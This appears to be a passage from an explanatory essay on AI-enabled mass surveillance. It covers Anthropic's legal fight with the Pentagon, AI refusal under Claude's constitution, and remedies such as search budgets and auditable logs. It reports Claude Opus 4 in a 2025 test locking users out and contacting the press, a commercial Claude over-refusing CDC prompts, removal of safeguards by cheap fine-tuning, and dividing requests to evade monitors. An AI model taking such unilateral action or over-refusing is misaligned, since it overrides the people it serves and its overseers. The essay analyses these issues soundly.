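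OpenAI had announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Boaz Barak, the OpenAI employee who imagined the automated tax agency, describes the deal in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*. He says the two sides agreed that the Pentagon would not use OpenAI's models for domestic mass surveillance, including by analysing commercially available data, or to direct lethal autonomous weapons. For the time being, OpenAI would not work with the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, and the contract did not cover domestic agencies such as the FBI. OpenAI could also build in its own safety systems and station its engineers with the customer. Amodei called the deal's safety layer "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. Barak thinks it is too early to tell, because the safeguards matter more than the wording of the contract.

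### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and had imposed the penalty without first giving it a hearing. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but not to punish Anthropic.

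The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 on 25 September that the Pentagon could label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might redesign Claude not to perform authorised tasks (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that the company had noble intentions but held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought that Congress had meant the law for sabotage and deception, and that a company openly enforcing its terms was guilty of neither. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

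The judges also disagreed about what made Anthropic a special risk. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model. If unpredictability is enough to make a company a special risk, the Pentagon could exclude any AI company it has a dispute with.

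On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Seventeen former officials filed a supporting brief warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of early December, the petition is pending and the label under the 2018 law remains in force.

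By June, without waiting for the courts, the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic's refusal inconvenienced the Pentagon for some months. It also made the use of AI for domestic surveillance a public issue, and Barak hopes the attention will lead the whole industry to adopt higher standards.

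### A limit that Anthropic could not enforce

Anthropic had much less power over military operations than the "veto power" Hegseth accused it of trying to seize. Lin found that its limits on military use were purely contractual, and that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. It also could not read the Pentagon's prompts or see the risk scores that a monitoring tool gave each one. The D.C. Circuit answered that Anthropic still shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever.

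So if an analyst had used Claude to profile a million Americans, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only if somebody told it. Microsoft likewise relied on the Guardian's sources to find out how Unit 8200 was using its servers. A supplier's refusal therefore does not replace disclosure by staff, and may depend on it. Even asking questions carried a risk. In his memo, Michael held it against Anthropic that one of its executives had asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, although Amodei had confirmed that the company did not object to that use.

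OpenAI may be better placed to provide this check if its safety systems and engineers can see what the models are doing. Barak argues that such safeguards don't need to be perfect, because mass surveillance takes a very large number of requests. Suppose a monitor detects only one in 10,000 improper requests. Someone who makes 100,000 of them has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of going undetected, while someone who makes one request about one journalist will almost certainly go undetected. This assumes that each improper request looks improper on its own. If an agency divides the work into routine requests, as in Barak's own tax example, the monitor may detect none of them.

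### Should a company have a veto?

Many people who dislike mass surveillance also dislike a technology company deciding what an elected government may do. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute think tank, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential technology keeping control over lawful military uses of it. Dwarkesh Patel sympathises with this objection. He imagines Elon Musk supplying satellite internet to the military while reserving the right to cut it off if Musk decides that Congress has not authorised a war. Patel says he would probably have rejected Anthropic's terms too if he had been in Hegseth's place.

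Patel objects to the punishment. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer made the same point at the May hearing, arguing that a government that doesn't trust a model can simply not buy it. The government's lawyer replied that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly.

On the staff view, a clerk's refusal is valuable even though she, like a company's executives, is unelected. But when forty clerks can each refuse, none of them controls the institution. When a company refuses, a few executives make one decision that applies everywhere the institution uses the software. The harder it is for the government to buy elsewhere, the closer that decision comes to a veto. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from. This weakens the objection that the company was overruling an elected government, but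 it also limits how much the refusal could restrain that government.

Patel predicts that by 2028 anyone will be able to download and run open models that can do whatever surveillance the best models of early 2027 could do. A government could then ignore any company's limits or refusal, since taking notes on a camera feed doesn't require the best model. Patel still admires Anthropic's stand because he thinks it helps establish a norm, and he considers norms the main protection left.

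The companies also have interests of their own. Anthropic told the court that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts because of its refusal, but a reputation for caution also helps it attract customers and staff. Its red line protects only Americans, and Amodei supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. OpenAI gained a customer by accepting terms that its rival had refused. The government can also put pressure on any of these companies in other ways. Patel points out that it controls permits for the power plants that data centres need, enforces competition law, and buys from the firms that supply AI companies with chips and money. A company that has lost money by refusing once may be slower to refuse again.

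### Refusal by the AI itself

A model that does the work of surveillance could also refuse it, even where its maker can't see how it is being used. Anthropic tries to encourage such refusals in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which describes the character and values it wants the model to have. Anthropic restates the view that staff are a check on power, and asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have required. Claude should refuse to help with them, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether power is legitimate, it should consider whether people are gaining it by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

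If this works, it restores the check that staff provided by refusing, and makes it stronger. A model doesn't risk a pension by refusing, and if one copy won't sort protesters by religion, the other copies probably won't either. Patel, who also wants models to have firm values, gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose sensors showed five incoming American missiles. Petrov judged it a false alarm and broke protocol by not reporting it to his superiors.

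There is little evidence that models refuse surveillance work. The D.C. Circuit noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. But the one case Lin's order describes involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was not trying to oppress anyone. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

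Models have also helped with surveillance. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to edit and debug code for a tool to monitor social media for protests against the Chinese government. The requests were for help with code, and OpenAI's investigators recognised the purpose only by looking at the accounts as a whole. The tool appeared to run on Llama, an open model from Meta, which supports Patel's point. These are individual cases that a company chose to publish, so they can't show how often models refuse.

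Barak's problem of missing context arises here too, and an institution that controls what a model sees can also change the model itself. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models and says that some specialised ones may not fully fit it. Retraining is easy for anyone who has a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), including users of open models. In 2023 researchers removed many of the safeguards from an OpenAI model by training it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. A manager who wants to get rid of forty camera operators' moral objections has to replace the operators one at a time, but retraining changes every copy of a model at once. The D.C. Circuit's ruling creates another problem for suppliers. If Anthropic's reasons for what it does to Claude don't matter legally, training Claude to refuse certain government requests may itself count as a security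 risk.

Many people would not want machines to act on their own judgment. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it gave the model access to a computer, evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users and an instruction to act boldly. The model sometimes locked the users out of their systems and emailed the press or law enforcement. Anthropic warned that it could do the same on the basis of misleading or incomplete information. Someone could exploit that by feeding a model forged evidence against a rival. Under its constitution, Claude should therefore object openly and decline to take part, as a conscientious objector would, but for now rule out unauthorised whistleblowing. That seems a sensible compromise while models are so easy to mislead, but it restores the staff's ability to refuse without their ability to disclose. If the model declines and the agency switches to another, the public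 may never find out what the first one refused to do.

Patel admits that "one person's virtue is another person's misalignment", and that somebody has to choose a model's values. He would like companies to write different constitutions for their models and let users pick, and he thinks it very dangerous for a government to prescribe them. But this would let a surveillance agency pick the model least likely to object.

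### A budget for searches

The law can limit surveillance without relying on anyone's conscience. The law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson propose "search and seizure budgets," which would cap the total amount of searching the police may do, even when each search is justified on its own. The cap would still hold if searches became cheaper, because it would limit the searching itself rather than the money spent on it.

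Suppose a state limits a city's police to 3,000 person-days of location records a month. Looking at one person's movements for all or part of a day uses one person-day.

| Use in one month | People | Days each | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspects in serious crimes | 20 | 30 | 600 |
| Stolen cars and missing people | 200 | 2 | 400 |
| Everyone near three robberies | 1,500 | 1 | 1,500 |
| Total | 1,720 | | 2,500 |

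The police have 500 person-days left. Identifying all 5,000 people at a protest march would take 5,000 person-days, more than the whole month's budget. Following the city's 400,000 drivers for a month would take 12 million person-days, or 333 years' budget. The police chief has to choose, much as a chief in 1995 had to decide which suspects deserved a team of officers.

A budget of person-days makes surveillance scarce again, but it doesn't restore the checks that individual staff provided, such as refusing to take part. Following one journalist for a month uses 30 person-days, or 1 per cent of the budget, and no officer has to agree to it. Warrants are therefore still needed alongside a budget.

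Legislators would also have to decide what counts against the budget. If each of the 56,534 faces scanned in the two Peterborough operations counted as one unit, those operations would use up more than a year and a half of the budget in the example. If only alerts counted, the police could scan the whole country and use very little of it. The choice depends on whether people lose privacy when a machine checks and discards their data, which the accounts of privacy discussed earlier disagree about. A determined government could also raise the budget in an emergency and never lower it, but it would have to do so in public, and voters could compare the new number with last year's.

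### Closing the data-broker loophole

A budget is of little use if the police can buy the same records from a company. A 1986 law generally bars American phone and internet companies from giving customers' records to the government without legal process, but it lets them share many of those records with other businesses. Brokers also collect location data from ordinary phone apps. The government can then buy what it would otherwise need a court order to get. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, filed a brief on this in Anthropic's case. Their *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* (2026) argues that intelligence agencies also take a narrow view of how far the Constitution protects such data.

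The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have required police and intelligence agencies to get a court order instead of buying the data. The House of Representatives passed it in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. Such a law would restore some scarcity, since a judge would have to approve each demand. It would also bind the government whichever model it used, which a supplier's red line can't do. But the ACLU and CDT also warn that agencies look for loopholes in privacy laws and that enforcement is weak. The NSA, for example, read the word "relevant" to cover every American phone record. The public learned of that reading only because of Snowden, so even a good statute needs some way for outsiders to learn how officials are applying it.

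### Logs that outsiders can check

Automated systems can record every search, and engineers can make those records very hard to alter secretly. The software gives each entry a short code calculated from the entry's contents and the code of the entry before it. If a manager deletes the five-hundredth search, every later code stops matching. The institution sends the latest code to an outside auditor each evening, so the manager can't recalculate those codes unnoticed. The auditor can't learn anything about the searches from the code and needs separate permission to read them.

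A log of this kind could reveal some of what staff used to disclose. An outsider who examined 10,000 audits by Barak's imaginary tax agency would expect about ten to be of journalists but would find 2,000. Barak argues that AI can extend oversight as well as surveillance, and a model could check every entry for such patterns. Flock's logs include the reason an officer types in for each search, and outsiders learned from them that Texas deputies had used the cameras to look for a woman who had had an abortion.

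An officer who expects outsiders to read the log can type "investigation" instead of the real reason. An agency can also run a second system that keeps no log, and the codes will still match on the first one. The larger weakness is that the auditor may not be independent. Inspectors general investigate American agencies, and President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night in January 2025. An auditor who answers to a court or the legislature would be harder to remove, as would several auditors controlled by different bodies.

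### Protecting the engineers

Someone has to tell the auditor about the second system, and that will probably be an engineer. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, protects certain employees of AI developers who report catastrophic risks, which it defines as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An engineer who discovers that a model is tracking protesters would have to look for protection elsewhere. Federal law lets most civil servants report an abuse of authority, but it leaves out the intelligence agencies, whose staff have separate and weaker protections. A better law would cover contractors and engineers as well as officials, and let them take classified evidence to a body outside their own agency. It would also protect reports of surveillance that may be lawful but that the public and legislators don't know about.

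Better legal protection for people who speak out would help, though not enough to make up for the missing staff. At the invented rate used earlier, a programme known to 20 people had a 2 per cent chance of exposure in a year. If legal protection made each of them ten times as likely to speak, the chance would rise to 18 per cent, well below the 63 per cent for a programme with 1,000 people and no protection. A government that ignores the law can also punish the engineer before the case is argued in court, as Binney's experience suggests.

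### AI for the person on the other side

Unlike these measures, an AI assistant might have helped the woman with the false Robodebt demand to find her old payslips. It could have searched her bank statements, worked out what she earned each fortnight, spotted that the agency had averaged her income and drafted the appeal. If an assistant cut each appeal from two hours to 15 minutes, the thousand innocent people with frozen bank accounts in the earlier example would save a total of 1,750 hours. Public funding for such help, as for defence lawyers, would make it available to people who can't pay.

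Patel doubts that AI can ever check governments as effectively as it helps them monitor people. He thinks AI amplifies whatever power each party already has, and governments start with a monopoly on force. That seems right for a government set on crushing its opponents, but a benefit agency in a working democracy usually has to respond to a well-documented appeal.

An assistant that helps people appeal comes closest to restoring mercy, since it lets them explain circumstances that the software left out. It works only if the agency has a hardship clause and an official with the power to use it. Otherwise, another program may reject the appeal in seconds. The person appealing also needs to know what the agency thinks she earned and where it got the figure, because an assistant cannot rebut evidence that the agency keeps secret.
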